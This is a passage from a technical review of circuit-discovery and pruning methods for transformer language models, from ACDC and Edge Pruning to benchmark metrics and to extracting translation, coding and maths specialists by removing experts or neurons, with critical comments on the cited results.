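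The toy model shows one way this can happen. When the circuit is limited to three edges, the program selects the route through A and B, whose total score is 1.8, over the route through C, whose total is 0.9. But most of the effect measured by A → B's score of 0.9 reached the logits through B's other outgoing edges, which the circuit leaves out, so the route through C may do more for the task.

### Why a ranking goes stale

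Scores from the intact model cover one removal at a time, but removing a whole set S changes the metric by

Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + higher terms

where aᵢ is the effect of removing part i alone, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of removing i and j together. A ranking by single-part effects ignores every bᵢⱼ. For two parts that back each other up, both single effects are 0 and b is −1, so the ranking discards both and the task fails. If the task needs both, each single effect is −1 and b is +1. Once one of the two has gone, the other is worthless, but it keeps its high rank.

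The number of interactions also grows as the circuit shrinks. Ten removed edges form 45 pairs, while removing 99 percent of the edges involves nearly every pair in the model. Most of these interactions are probably tiny, but the ranking is least reliable for the smallest circuits, where the choice of each remaining edge matters most.

EAP-IG reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. It computes gradients at inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts, which weaken the task signal throughout the model, but in a small circuit a few parts receive the full signal and the rest receive none. A researcher can instead re-score the remaining parts after each cut, possibly with some training in between, but each round requires a new set of scores.

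### ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which tests each edge in the current circuit so that its measurements stay up to date.

1. Start with the full graph and choose a tolerance τ.
2. Take the components in order, from the logits back towards the input.
3. For each edge into the current component, apply interchange ablation and measure how far the output moves from the full model's.
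4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue until every remaining component has had its turn.

If either of two parts is enough for the task, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because removing it changes nothing. Removing the other would then break the task, so ACDC keeps it. The circuit works, but which part it contains depends on the order of testing, and nothing in the result shows that a substitute exists.

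ACDC tests each removal separately rather than minimising an overall measure of error, so small losses can add up. With τ = 0.001, for example, a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.0009 would all pass, but together they would raise it by 0.9. The researcher also can't set the circuit's size directly and has to try several values of τ.

The main obstacle is compute, since every edge needs its own run. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put ACDC's practical limit at a few hundred examples and models below a billion parameters. CodeLlama-13B, the largest model they studied, has 3.88 million edges.

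### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues' own method, Edge Pruning, decides on all the edges together. It searches for the circuit C that solves

minimise E[ D( p_G(y | x) ‖ p_C(y | x, x′) ) ], subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

Here x is a clean prompt, x′ is its corrupted version, and p_G and p_C are the output distributions of the full model and the circuit. D is the KL divergence, E is an average over prompt pairs, |C|/|G| is the share of edges kept, and c is the minimum share that must be removed.

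Trying every subset of edges is impossible, so Edge Pruning gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1 and trains the masks by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights frozen. The edge from j to i carries

z·yⱼ + (1 − z)·y′ⱼ

where yⱼ is component j's output in the circuit and y′ⱼ its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 applies interchange ablation. During training, each mask is a random number whose distribution depends on a learned parameter. The method stretches this number to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips it back to between 0 and 1, so many masks land on exactly 0 or 1 while the parameters still receive gradients. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns every mask into a yes or no.

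The size constraint becomes a penalty added to the divergence:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here, s is the share of edges removed, and t is a target that rises during training. The method trains the masks to lower the loss and λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the penalty grows if the circuit stays too large. With edge masks alone, training often stalled while the circuits were still large, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each component that can remove all its outgoing edges at once.

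Because Edge Pruning trains the masks together, an edge's value depends on which other edges are currently present. On a version of the names task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the next-best method's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, the circuit it found matched the full model on a logic task with less than 0.04 percent of the edges, or about 1,550.

This method takes a full training run. It also uses a lot of memory, because each component now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, and the program has to store those outputs separately instead of keeping one running total. Each run produces a circuit of a single size, with no ranking of its parts, so plotting a size curve requires a separate training run for each point.

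### Attribution first, masks second

The two approaches can be combined, with attribution discarding the edges that clearly don't matter and training choosing among the rest. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) does this on the names task in GPT-2 Small. It runs EAP with a generous threshold, then uses the surviving edges and their scores to initialise Edge Pruning. All three methods in the comparison removed about 94 percent of the edges.

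| Method | Time | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | 3.13 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 3.48 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 s | 3.42 |

The often-quoted speed-up of 46 percent is relative to Edge Pruning, and EAP alone is still hundreds of times faster than the hybrid. But at this size, EAP lost some of the S-Inhibition Heads, which matter only through their effect on the Name Mover Heads and receive low individual scores. The hybrid kept all four because its generous first cut left them in and the mask training then retained them. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and model, and did not tune the threshold for the first cut. A cut that is too severe removes cooperating parts before the mask training can retain them.

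### Ordinary pruning keeps too many heads

Engineers have long pruned networks to make them smaller and faster, usually with scores that take much less computation than patching. In *APP* (Accelerated Path Patching), Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a method could find circuits. They chose FLAP, which scores attention heads by the size of their weights and how their activations vary, and compared it with an automated form of path patching in GPT-2 Small.

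At matched performance, the path-patching circuits were at least 48 percent smaller than FLAP's on each of five tasks. For choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, the path-patching circuit had 5 heads and FLAP's had 87. FLAP gives high scores to generally active heads whether or not they help with the task, and may give low scores to specialised ones. Andersen and colleagues' contrastive version of FLAP scores the difference between a head's activations on clean and corrupted prompts. This cut the circuit from 87 heads to 38, including all five that path patching found.

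This doesn't show that pruning in general finds larger circuits, since Edge Pruning is also a form of pruning. Unlike Edge Pruning, FLAP doesn't measure how a head affects the answer.

Andersen and colleagues therefore use pruning only to shorten the list of heads to search. They stop each version of FLAP just before performance drops sharply, combine the heads that either version retained, and run path patching on those. This removed 56 percent of the heads from the search on average and reduced the computation needed for path patching by about 60 to 93 percent. The circuits' average performance fell from 76 to 70 percent of the full model's. Path patching can't recover a head that pruning has discarded, and on the names task in GPT-2 Large, the final circuit contained fewer than half of the heads that full path patching found.

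### Removing neurons inside the blocks that stay

An edge-based circuit usually treats an MLP block as a single unit, so one surviving edge can keep thousands of neurons in the circuit. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, train masks for whole blocks, heads and single neurons at the same time. Their loss is

(1 − λ)(faithfulness loss + task loss) + λ·(expected number of parts kept)

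The faithfulness loss is the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, and the task loss penalises the circuit unless it scores the right answer above the wrong one by a set margin. If training switches off a block, it also switches off everything inside that block.

The table shows their results for GPT-2 Small. The third column follows from the first two. On the names task, the removed blocks account for 50 of the 73.6 points. The other 23.6 points come from neurons in the blocks that stayed, and represent 47 percent of the neurons in those blocks.

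| Task | MLP blocks removed | All MLP neurons removed | Neurons removed inside retained blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 50% | 73.6% | 47% |
| Gendered pronouns | 75% | 91.1% | 64% |
| Greater-than | 50% | 90.9% | 82% |

On greater-than, the circuit's output was nearly as close to the full model's as Edge Pruning's was, with a KL divergence of 0.048 against 0.044. On the names task, the smaller circuit was about as accurate (96 and 95 percent) but matched the full model's output less closely. Its KL divergence was 0.466 against 0.169, and its logit difference rose to 5.0, compared with 3.6 for Edge Pruning.

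Whenever researchers train masks on a task, they risk getting a sub-network that solves it in a new way. Haider and colleagues argue that zero and mean ablation increase this risk because, unlike interchange ablation, they don't present the circuit with evidence for a wrong answer. In their tests, DiscoGP, a mask-learning method that uses zero ablation, found a circuit with a logit difference of 8.75 on the names task but a KL divergence of 6.7 from the full model.

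Training took 350 seconds and 6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33 gigabytes for Edge Pruning. It used less memory because it didn't have to store every component's output separately. The circuit specifies which parts are kept, but not which connections between them are needed. The weight on the size penalty, λ, has to be chosen carefully because performance in GPT-2 Small held steady up to λ = 0.975 and then fell sharply.

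### Judging a method at every size

Two methods can change places depending on the circuit size at which a researcher compares them. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, therefore scores the whole faithfulness curve. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that retains a share k of the edges, its two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

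CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. Circuits that match the full model at every size give a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If they favor the right answer twice as strongly as the model does at every size, CPR rises to 2, but CMD worsens to 1. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

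The benchmark selects edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so one set of scores produces two families of circuits. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, EAP and EAP-IG both have a CMD of 0.03, but their CPRs are 1.20 and 1.85. Starting Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores raised CPR to 2.37 and left CMD at 0.03.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because the metric penalises a method for correctly identifying parts that work against the answer. These parts have large absolute scores, so they enter even small circuits and lower faithfulness. To address this, Nikankin and colleagues reserve a fixed proportion of each circuit for edges with positive scores, but the best proportion varies with the model and task.

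CPR has problems too. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, a few circuits with very high faithfulness can hide others that fail. The integral also gives most of its weight to large circuits. If edges enter in random order, faithfulness stays near 0 until half of them are present and then climbs to 1, which gives a CPR of about 0.25. The range from 0.1 to 1 percent of the edges has a width of only 0.009, so a method that finds a perfect circuit at 0.1 percent gains almost nothing over one that needs 1 percent.

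### Learning the ranking itself

The method at the top of the benchmark's leaderboard in September 2026 learns a single ranking that has to work at every size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every part a score s, initially 0, and repeat four steps:

1. Draw a circuit size k at random.
2. Give each part the mask σ(s + c), where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and c is the constant that makes the masks add up to k.
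3. Run the model with each part mixed between its current and corrupted values, as in Edge Pruning.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the metric.

Suppose three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For k = 1, their masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and for k = 2 they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask increases with k, so each circuit is contained in the next larger one, like the nesting dolls the method is named after. No size penalty is necessary because k sets the size directly.

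After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients. In later steps, the masks differ between parts, so each gradient is computed on a model in which the low-ranked parts are already mostly switched off. The ranking therefore keeps adjusting to the reduced models it will be used to build. This addresses the problem that scores from the intact model go out of date as parts are removed.

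Nesting the circuits seems to do little harm in practice, although the best circuit of 100 edges need not lie inside the best circuit of 1,000. Two other mask-learning methods produced nearly nested circuits even though they were trained separately at each size. They scored lower than Matryoshka Attribution and used about 50 times as much compute.

On the leaderboard's hidden test set, the edge version averages a CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But a score that high also means that its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. The training maximises the logit difference, so it rewards leaving out parts of the model that reduce that difference.

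Arora and colleagues introduced compactness to measure success at small sizes, which makes it more relevant than CPR for finding the smallest circuit that still works. It measures how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over a logarithmic scale of sizes, so that the range from 10 percent to 1 percent counts as much as the range from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Matryoshka Attribution mostly loses its lead on this measure. Depending on the type of part, it is either ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind. Drawing small values of k more often during training puts it ahead but somewhat worsens its CPR.

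## Can an extracted sub-network run as a smaller model?

The circuits that path attribution and ACDC find usually can't run by themselves, because the test that scores them keeps the rest of the model running. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 Small, uses a typical test. It applies interchange ablation to every edge outside the circuit, so the circuit still receives vectors from all the rest of the model's components. Making a smaller model means deleting those components, and the remaining ones then have to work without the vectors or with constants in their place.

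### What the ablated parts still supply

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, measured how much an ablation changes the vector passed along an edge. They used the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after ablation, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the average similarity was 0.996 for interchange ablation, 0.943 for mean ablation, and 0.597 after swapping in a completely different sentence.

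Yu and colleagues infer that ablated edges may still carry a lot of information about the task. The similarity alone doesn't show that they carry the answer, since the part of a vector that separates "Mary" from "John" may be very small. But they still carry whatever the two prompts have in common, and deleting the edges removes that too.

Edges are also a poor unit for compression, because a component with even one remaining edge must keep all its weights. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, ACDC's circuit for factual recall kept 2.55 percent of the edges but 85 percent of the nodes (counting a head's query, key, value and output separately), so deleting every unused node would have left most of the model in place.

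### Known circuits on their own

Yu and colleagues then set every edge outside the circuit to zero and counted correct answers. ACDC's circuit for the names task picked the right name 51.6 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Its circuit for factual recall, with prompts such as "The capital city of Canada is", was right 0.1 percent of the time. But on syntactic agreement, where the model must rank "themselves" above "herself" after "Many girls insulted", the circuit was right 85.2 percent of the time.

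*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, added EAP and split agreement into six tasks, two of which appear here.

| Task | Chance | ACDC | EAP | DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun | 50% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 98.5% |
| Determiner with an irregular noun | 50% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 95.8% |
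| Names | 50% | 51.6% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Factual recall | about 0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 93.1% |

DiscoGP, the zero-ablation method mentioned earlier, is their own. It learns masks for edges and individual weights at the same time. On the names task, it kept 2.03 percent of the edges and 1.79 percent of the weights. The ACDC and EAP circuits kept more edges than that and still failed, so they can't have failed because they were too small. GPT-2 Small evidently contains small sub-networks that can do these tasks on their own, but ACDC and EAP select other edges.

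The comparison puts ACDC and EAP at a disadvantage because they choose edges under mean or interchange ablation, and so don't select for edges that only supply a constant. Yu and colleagues report that ACDC's names circuit also scores 51.6 percent under mean ablation, which would answer this objection. However, that result may be a copying error, because its accuracy and edge share are identical to those for the names task under zero ablation, and its other two scores are identical to those for an agreement task.

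In 2024 Yu and colleagues concluded that the known circuits were not faithful. The revision concludes, more cautiously, that a collection of important parts doesn't always form a mechanism that works by itself, and it introduces a separate word, "sheaf", for a collection that does.

Even DiscoGP's sub-networks are some way from being usable small models. On the names task, a sub-network only has to score "Mary" above "John", not above every other word in the vocabulary. In the 2024 paper, Yu and colleagues also computed the KL divergence over the candidate answers alone. This may be why Haider and colleagues found DiscoGP's output on this task so far from the full model's. DiscoGP also removes weights by setting them to zero, which leaves zeros scattered through matrices of the original dimensions. The computer still stores and multiplies these zeros unless it has special support for sparse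 matrices.

### Deleting whole components from GPT-2 Small

García-Carrasco and colleagues delete whole heads and MLP blocks instead. Hardware computes all the heads of a layer together in a few large matrix multiplications, so it is hard to save anything by cutting single edges. Like ACDC, their algorithm works backwards from the last layer, but it tests heads and, optionally, MLP blocks rather than edges. If ablating a component raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a threshold α, the algorithm deletes that component from the model.

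The procedure removes a head if ablating it increases the divergence by less than a threshold α, which was 0.0188 for the names task with MLP blocks included. If the divergence so far is 0.020, the procedure removes a head whose ablation raises it to 0.024 and keeps one whose ablation raises it to 0.060. It needs no training and only 150 prompts for the names task or 250 for the others.

Under mean ablation, as noted earlier, a constant replaces whatever is deleted. If the second and third of three heads go, then

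x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + h₃(x) becomes x + h₁(x) + c

where c is the sum of the two deleted heads' average outputs. In GPT-2 Small a head has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights and an MLP block has 2 × 768 × 3,072, or about 4.7 million. The constant has 768 numbers, however many heads it replaces.

The table gives results with mean ablation, averaged over five runs. In the acronym task, the model predicts the last letter of a three-letter acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". Accuracy changes are in percentage points relative to the full model.

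| Task | What could be deleted | Accuracy | Change | Parameters removed | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | Heads | 99.92% | +9.3 | 32.88% | 84% |
| Acronyms | Heads and MLP blocks | 78.64% | −12.0 | 63.70% | 86% |
| Names | Heads | 100.00% | +2.9 | 28.66% | 58% |
| Names | Heads and MLP blocks | 96.53% | −1.7 | 72.31% | 83% |
| Greater-than | Heads | 100.00% | 0.0 | 32.65% | 78% |
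| Greater-than | Heads and MLP blocks | 99.84% | −0.1 | 82.77% | 88% |

Heads hold a third of the parameters counted here, so deleting heads alone can't remove more than that. The acronym model comes close to this limit because it keeps only two of the 144 heads. The smallest greater-than model has about as many parameters as three MLP blocks and two heads.

These percentages leave out the embeddings, which García-Carrasco and colleagues treat as lookup tables that should be kept. The embeddings make up about 39 million of GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters. Including them lowers the size reduction for the greater-than model from 83 percent to about 57 percent.

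Zero ablation worked much less well. On the acronym task, the model tolerated a reduction of up to about 20 percent before accuracy fell quickly towards zero. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute this to the disruption that zeroing causes in later components. But DiscoGP found far smaller working sub-networks with zero ablation, so part of the problem probably comes from deleting whole components one at a time.

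With zero ablation on greater-than, accuracy jumped back to 100 percent when about half of the model had been removed, and approached 100 percent again when almost nothing was left. This is probably because the task accepts any later year in the century, so a model that always answers "99" is always right. High accuracy on greater-than is therefore weak evidence that the model still compares years. The KL threshold gives some protection, but as in ACDC, small losses can add up.

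For the names task, the extracted model may also depend on the prompt template. García-Carrasco and colleagues used only one of fifteen sentence templates, with every important word at a fixed position, and tested the model on no other. The constants are averages over these sentences, so they can store whatever the template always implies, including that a name comes next.

### Which heads survive

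The extracted models contain surprisingly few of the heads that researchers identified by hand. On the names task, the version without MLP deletion kept 57 percent of them and the smaller version kept 36 percent. The corresponding figures were 20 and 40 percent for acronyms, and 38 and 25 percent for greater-than. At most 6 percent of the heads outside the hand-found circuits survived.

García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the missing heads partly to their small contributions. In the acronym circuit, two or three of the eight heads account for nearly all the performance. Other heads may matter in the original analysis because their output varies between prompts, but the model may still do the task when a constant replaces that output. The order of deletion can also affect which of several interchangeable heads remains, as it can with ACDC. An extracted model therefore shows one set of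 components that is enough for the tested prompts, but it can't be used to check whether the hand-found circuit was complete.

### Compared with training a small model

Distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs, can also produce a small model for a narrow task. García-Carrasco and colleagues trained students to match the logits of GPT-2 Small. The students had the same architecture as GPT-2 Small but fewer layers, and were no larger than the extracted models. They scored 11 percent on acronyms, 2 percent on names and 93 percent on greater-than, compared with 79, 97 and 99.8 percent for the smaller extracted models.

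This comparison is weak evidence of how good a small model could be. The students were trained from scratch on the same few hundred prompts, and García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the failures to the shortage of data. Extraction has a large advantage here because the retained weights already contain what GPT-2 Small learned from its original training text. A fairer comparison would train the students on many more prompts, which the full model could label automatically. The students did well on only one task, and a model can get a perfect score on that task by always giving the same answer.

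### Cutting experts out of a 20-billion-parameter model

GPT-2 Small is tiny, and its three tasks each require only one token of output. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) attempted something closer to practical use in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*. They cut a translation model out of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20.9 billion parameters, and had it write whole translations.

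GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 24 layers has 32 small MLP blocks, called experts, where an ordinary transformer has one large block. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates only the top four. The layer then computes

x″ = x′ + Σₑ wₑ · fₑ(x′)

where fₑ is the output of expert e and wₑ is its weight. The four active experts' weights add up to 1, and the rest are zero.

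This design makes deletion easier than in GPT-2 Small. Each expert already contributes nothing to most tokens, so the later layers usually ran without its output during training. When a researcher deletes an expert that the router would have chosen, the remaining expert with the next-highest router score takes its place and the weights still add up to 1, so the researcher doesn't need to replace the deleted expert's output with a constant.

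To choose which experts to delete, Martin and colleagues gave the model passages to translate and averaged each expert's weight over all the tokens, an average they call the routing mass. An expert that is active on half of the tokens with a weight of 0.2 has a routing mass of 0.1, while one that is active on 2 percent of tokens with a weight of 0.9 has only 0.018. Ranking experts by routing mass measures how much the model uses them. It involves no gradients, corrupted prompts or ablations, so it doesn't estimate how deleting an expert would affect the translation.

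They then deleted the experts with the lowest routing mass in each layer. They kept more experts in layers where the choice of experts depends most on the language, and at least four in every layer. They also kept the attention heads, embeddings and routers, except for the routers' entries for deleted experts. The savings were still large because experts hold over 90 percent of the parameters.

### How much translation quality survives

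Martin and colleagues scored the translations with xCOMET, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1. On FLoRes, a standard set of translated sentences, the full model averaged 0.942 across both directions between English and five other languages. The table shows how far the smaller models fell below that score, with and without recovery training.

| Experts removed | Parameters left | Loss without training | Loss after distillation |
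|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.3 billion | 0.012 | – |
| 62.5% | 9.0 billion | 0.046 | – |
| 68.75% | 7.8 billion | 0.082 | 0.038 |
| 75% | 6.6 billion | – | 0.039 |
| 81.25% | 5.4 billion | – | 0.052 |
| 87.5% | 4.2 billion | every output fails | 0.071 |

The score depends heavily on which experts are kept. In a separate test on four languages, the full model scored 0.883 and the model with a selected half of its experts scored 0.864. When Martin and colleagues removed a random half instead, the score fell to 0.377.

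The heavily cut models fail mostly by getting stuck in endless reasoning loops, producing malformed output or never giving a final answer. Martin and colleagues score each such failure as zero, but the translations that the models do complete can still score well. The average loss therefore combines failed outputs with any decline in the quality of completed translations. A loss of 0.082 would result if 9 percent of the outputs failed and the rest were as good as before. The high scores of the completed translations suggest that cutting the model harms its ability to follow the instruction and stop at the right time before it harms translation itself. They don't prove that the ability to translate is undamaged, because the successful outputs may come from easier sentences.

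### What recovery training restores

For recovery training, the full model translated 10,000 English passages into German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, and the cut model trained on those translations with all of its remaining weights free to change. With 68.75 percent of the experts removed, this closed more than half of the gap. With 87.5 percent removed, the model failed on every input before recovery training but was a usable translator afterward, even though each layer had only four experts left and the router always selected all four.

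Most of the remaining loss is in translation out of English. With 87.5 percent removed, translation into English scored 0.930, down 0.028, while translation out of English scored 0.812, down 0.114. Egyptian Arabic and Bengali recovered less well than the five languages in the table.

Martin and colleagues say in their abstract that the model with 75 percent of its experts removed recovers baseline performance, which is a generous description of a loss of 0.039. TranslateGemma-4B, which Google trained specifically for translation, has 4.3 billion parameters and scored 0.945 on the same test, while the extracted model of about that size scored 0.871. The extracted model needed far less translation training, so the comparison isn't equal, but someone who just wants a good small translator would choose TranslateGemma.

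Removing half of the experts shrinks the 16-bit weights from 39 to 21 gibibytes of memory, and removing 87.5 percent shrinks them to 7.8. It doesn't reduce the computation per token in the expert layers, because each token still passes through four experts.

### Is the remaining half a translation sub-network?

The selection used four languages: German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. Russian, Spanish and Mandarin played no part in it, yet without any recovery training their scores held up about as well as the others' as the model shrank. When Martin and colleagues ranked the experts separately for each of the four languages and removed 75 percent, the four selections had a lot in common. Of all the experts that appeared in at least one selection, 58 percent appeared in all four, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. They interpret this as evidence of a sub-network for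 translation in general. (Russian, Spanish and Mandarin were part of the recovery training, so the scores after distillation say nothing about unseen languages.)

They also inverted the ranking and deleted the experts with the highest routing mass. The score fell faster than with random deletion, and fastest when they also inverted the allocation between layers. They conclude that many of the retained experts are functionally important as well as sufficient. The experiment shows that routing mass contains useful information, but removing those experts could damage almost anything the model does, and Martin and colleagues tested only translation.

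Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, give a reason for doubt. They cut experts from the same model, keeping in each layer a set that closely reproduced the layer's original output on a sample of text. With general text as the sample, they could remove about half of the experts before scores on mathematics and general-knowledge tests fell below the full model's, and further cuts lowered the scores more sharply. Experts selected using English text also worked for questions in six other languages after moderate cuts, but did worse when few experts remained.

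So half of GPT-OSS-20B's experts may be dispensable for many purposes, and good translations with 50 percent removed aren't enough to show that part of the model is devoted to translation. Results with 70 or 75 percent removed are more informative, because the text used to choose the experts starts to matter at that point. The direct test would be to run the translation model on mathematics, and to run a model of the same size, cut using general text, on translation.

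### Coding specialists, and a simpler way to save memory

Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, made a similar cut for programming in two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and did measure performance on other text. With half its experts removed, the Qwen model solved 89.6 percent of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises, compared with 89.0 percent for the full model. On a second set, MBPP+, its score fell from 77.2 to 72.8 percent. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2 percent on code and by 131 percent on general conversation.

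Jha also shows that perplexity can be badly misleading, so it is weak evidence that coding separates cleanly from everything else. A Qwen model that kept a random half of its experts had better perplexity on code than the full model, but solved only 31 percent of HumanEval+ problems. The damage to general abilities is probably real, but its size is uncertain without tests of what the model can still do.

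Jha also tried to isolate the coding experts by ranking each expert on the ratio of its contribution on code to its contribution on general text. Keeping only the top half of that ranking reduced the Qwen model's HumanEval+ score to 20 percent. This method discards experts that contribute heavily to every kind of text, and the model can't write code without them. A working specialist therefore has to include many general-purpose experts. *EMO* (2026), a method for training new models, tries to make groups of experts more self-contained from the start. Its router picks a pool of experts for each document and keeps every token of the document within that pool.

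The best ranking depends on the model. On Gemma with half the experts kept, routing mass worked best, scoring 89.0 percent on HumanEval+, while REAP, a ranking that also takes the size of each expert's output into account, scored 76.2 percent. On Qwen, REAP was better, and a model cut to a quarter of its experts by routing mass stopped working. In the translation case, Martin and colleagues had to retrain all the weights to recover performance. Jha kept the experts frozen, trained less than 1 percent of the parameters, and still recovered about half of the loss on HumanEval+ in a Qwen model with a quarter of its experts.

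Quantization is an alternative to extraction for saving memory. It stores every weight with fewer bits and removes none. The full Qwen model at 3 bits per weight takes 17.1 gigabytes. It did as well on HumanEval+ as the half-sized model at 8 bits, which takes 19.75 gigabytes, and solved 4.8 percentage points more of MBPP+. Removing experts worked better only when memory was so limited that the full model had to drop to about 2 bits. At around 13 gigabytes, the half-sized model at 5 bits solved 91.5 percent of HumanEval+, compared with 84.8 and 89.6 percent for two 2-bit versions of the full model. Jha recommends quantizing down to 3 bits before removing any experts.

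## How does performance fall as parts are removed, and how much of the shape comes from the measurement?

Without recovery training, the translation model cut from GPT-OSS-20B lost quality slowly at first and later failed on every input. Such a drop can mean that the model has lost something the task requires. It can also come from the scoring, because some scores make a gradual decline look sudden. To distinguish these causes, researchers need to measure performance at many sizes with more than one kind of score.

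### Cutting neurons from maths and code models

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) measured curves of this kind for four Qwen2.5 models, one mathematics model and one code model at each of two sizes, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They deleted MLP neurons outright, which made the models smaller, and did not remove any attention heads.

To rank the neurons, they ran 800 prompts from the model's own task and 800 from each of two "distractor" tasks, reading comprehension and everyday conversation. They averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the tokens of each prompt and computed its selectivity:

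S = (μ_target − μ_distractor) / (σ + ε)

Here μ_target and μ_distractor are the neuron's average activations on the two sets of prompts, σ is its standard deviation over all prompts, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If σ is 0.2, a neuron averaging 0.6 on maths and 0.2 on the distractors scores 2, and one averaging 0.2 and 0.4 scores −1.

Selectivity measures how distinctively a neuron responds to the task, not how much the answer depends on that neuron. Siam and colleagues point out that a neuron with activations of 0.5 on the task and 0.8 on the distractors can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is far more active on the task. The ranking can therefore discard useful general-purpose neurons, as Jha's ratio-based ranking did with experts. The score also uses activations only from the prompts, so it doesn't measure which neurons matter while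 the model writes its answer.

Siam and colleagues deleted the least selective neurons in steps of about 5 percent, up to 35 percent, taking the same share from every layer. They tested the maths models on about 1,300 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and the code models on HumanEval's 164 Python exercises. They also counted runaway outputs, which either repeat themselves endlessly or never produce the token that ends the answer. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the runaway rate, both in percent.

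| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 (0.5) | 84.0 (0.9) | 85.4 (0) | 62.8 (0) |
| 5% | 93.3 (0.7) | 82.5 (1.2) | 81.7 (0) | 47.6 (0) |
| 10% | 92.2 (2.4) | 82.1 (1.4) | 79.3 (2.0) | 45.1 (2.5) |
| 15% | 89.2 (16.9) | 76.5 (4.4) | 74.4 (1.5) | 38.4 (7.5) |
| 20% | 85.7 (27.5) | 68.9 (5.6) | 65.9 (6.0) | 32.9 (18.0) |
| 25% | 82.9 (45.7) | 63.0 (10.6) | 59.8 (7.5) | 22.0 (52.5) |
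| 30% | 68.7 (99.7) | 47.4 (28.1) | 51.2 (11.5) | 19.5 (54.0) |
| 35% | 57.8 (99.5) | 22.4 (58.5) | 43.3 (13.0) | 6.7 (92.0) |

The runaway rates for the code models are all multiples of 0.5 percentage points, but with 164 exercises, each output would change the rate by 0.6 points. The rates probably come from a separate set of 200 prompts, so the two figures for a code model may describe different answers.

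Two control experiments show that it matters which neurons go. Removing random neurons, with two different random seeds, did more damage than the selective cut in every model and at every size. Removing the most selective neurons first did far more. The models were close to failure at about 5 percent, and at about 10 percent they got nothing right and often produced nonsense. (Whether those neurons serve only maths or only code is a separate question.)

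### Where the curves bend

Siam and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy falls sharply beyond a robustness threshold of 15 to 20 percent, but their figures don't support a threshold common to all the models.

The 7B maths model lost 3.5 points between 15 and 20 percent of neurons removed, 2.8 points in the next step, and 14.2 points between 25 and 30 percent. The smaller maths model had its largest drop, 25 points, in the final step. The 7B code model declined almost steadily, losing between 6 and 9 points in every step after 15 percent. The smaller code model had its largest drop, 15 points, with the first 5 percent of its neurons. Three of the four curves get steeper somewhere after 10 percent, but only the 7B maths model has a long gentle slope followed by an abrupt fall.

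Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A score near 75 percent on the 164 code exercises has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and Siam and colleagues ran each code test only once. The maths test is eight times as large and has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance can't explain a drop of 14 points.

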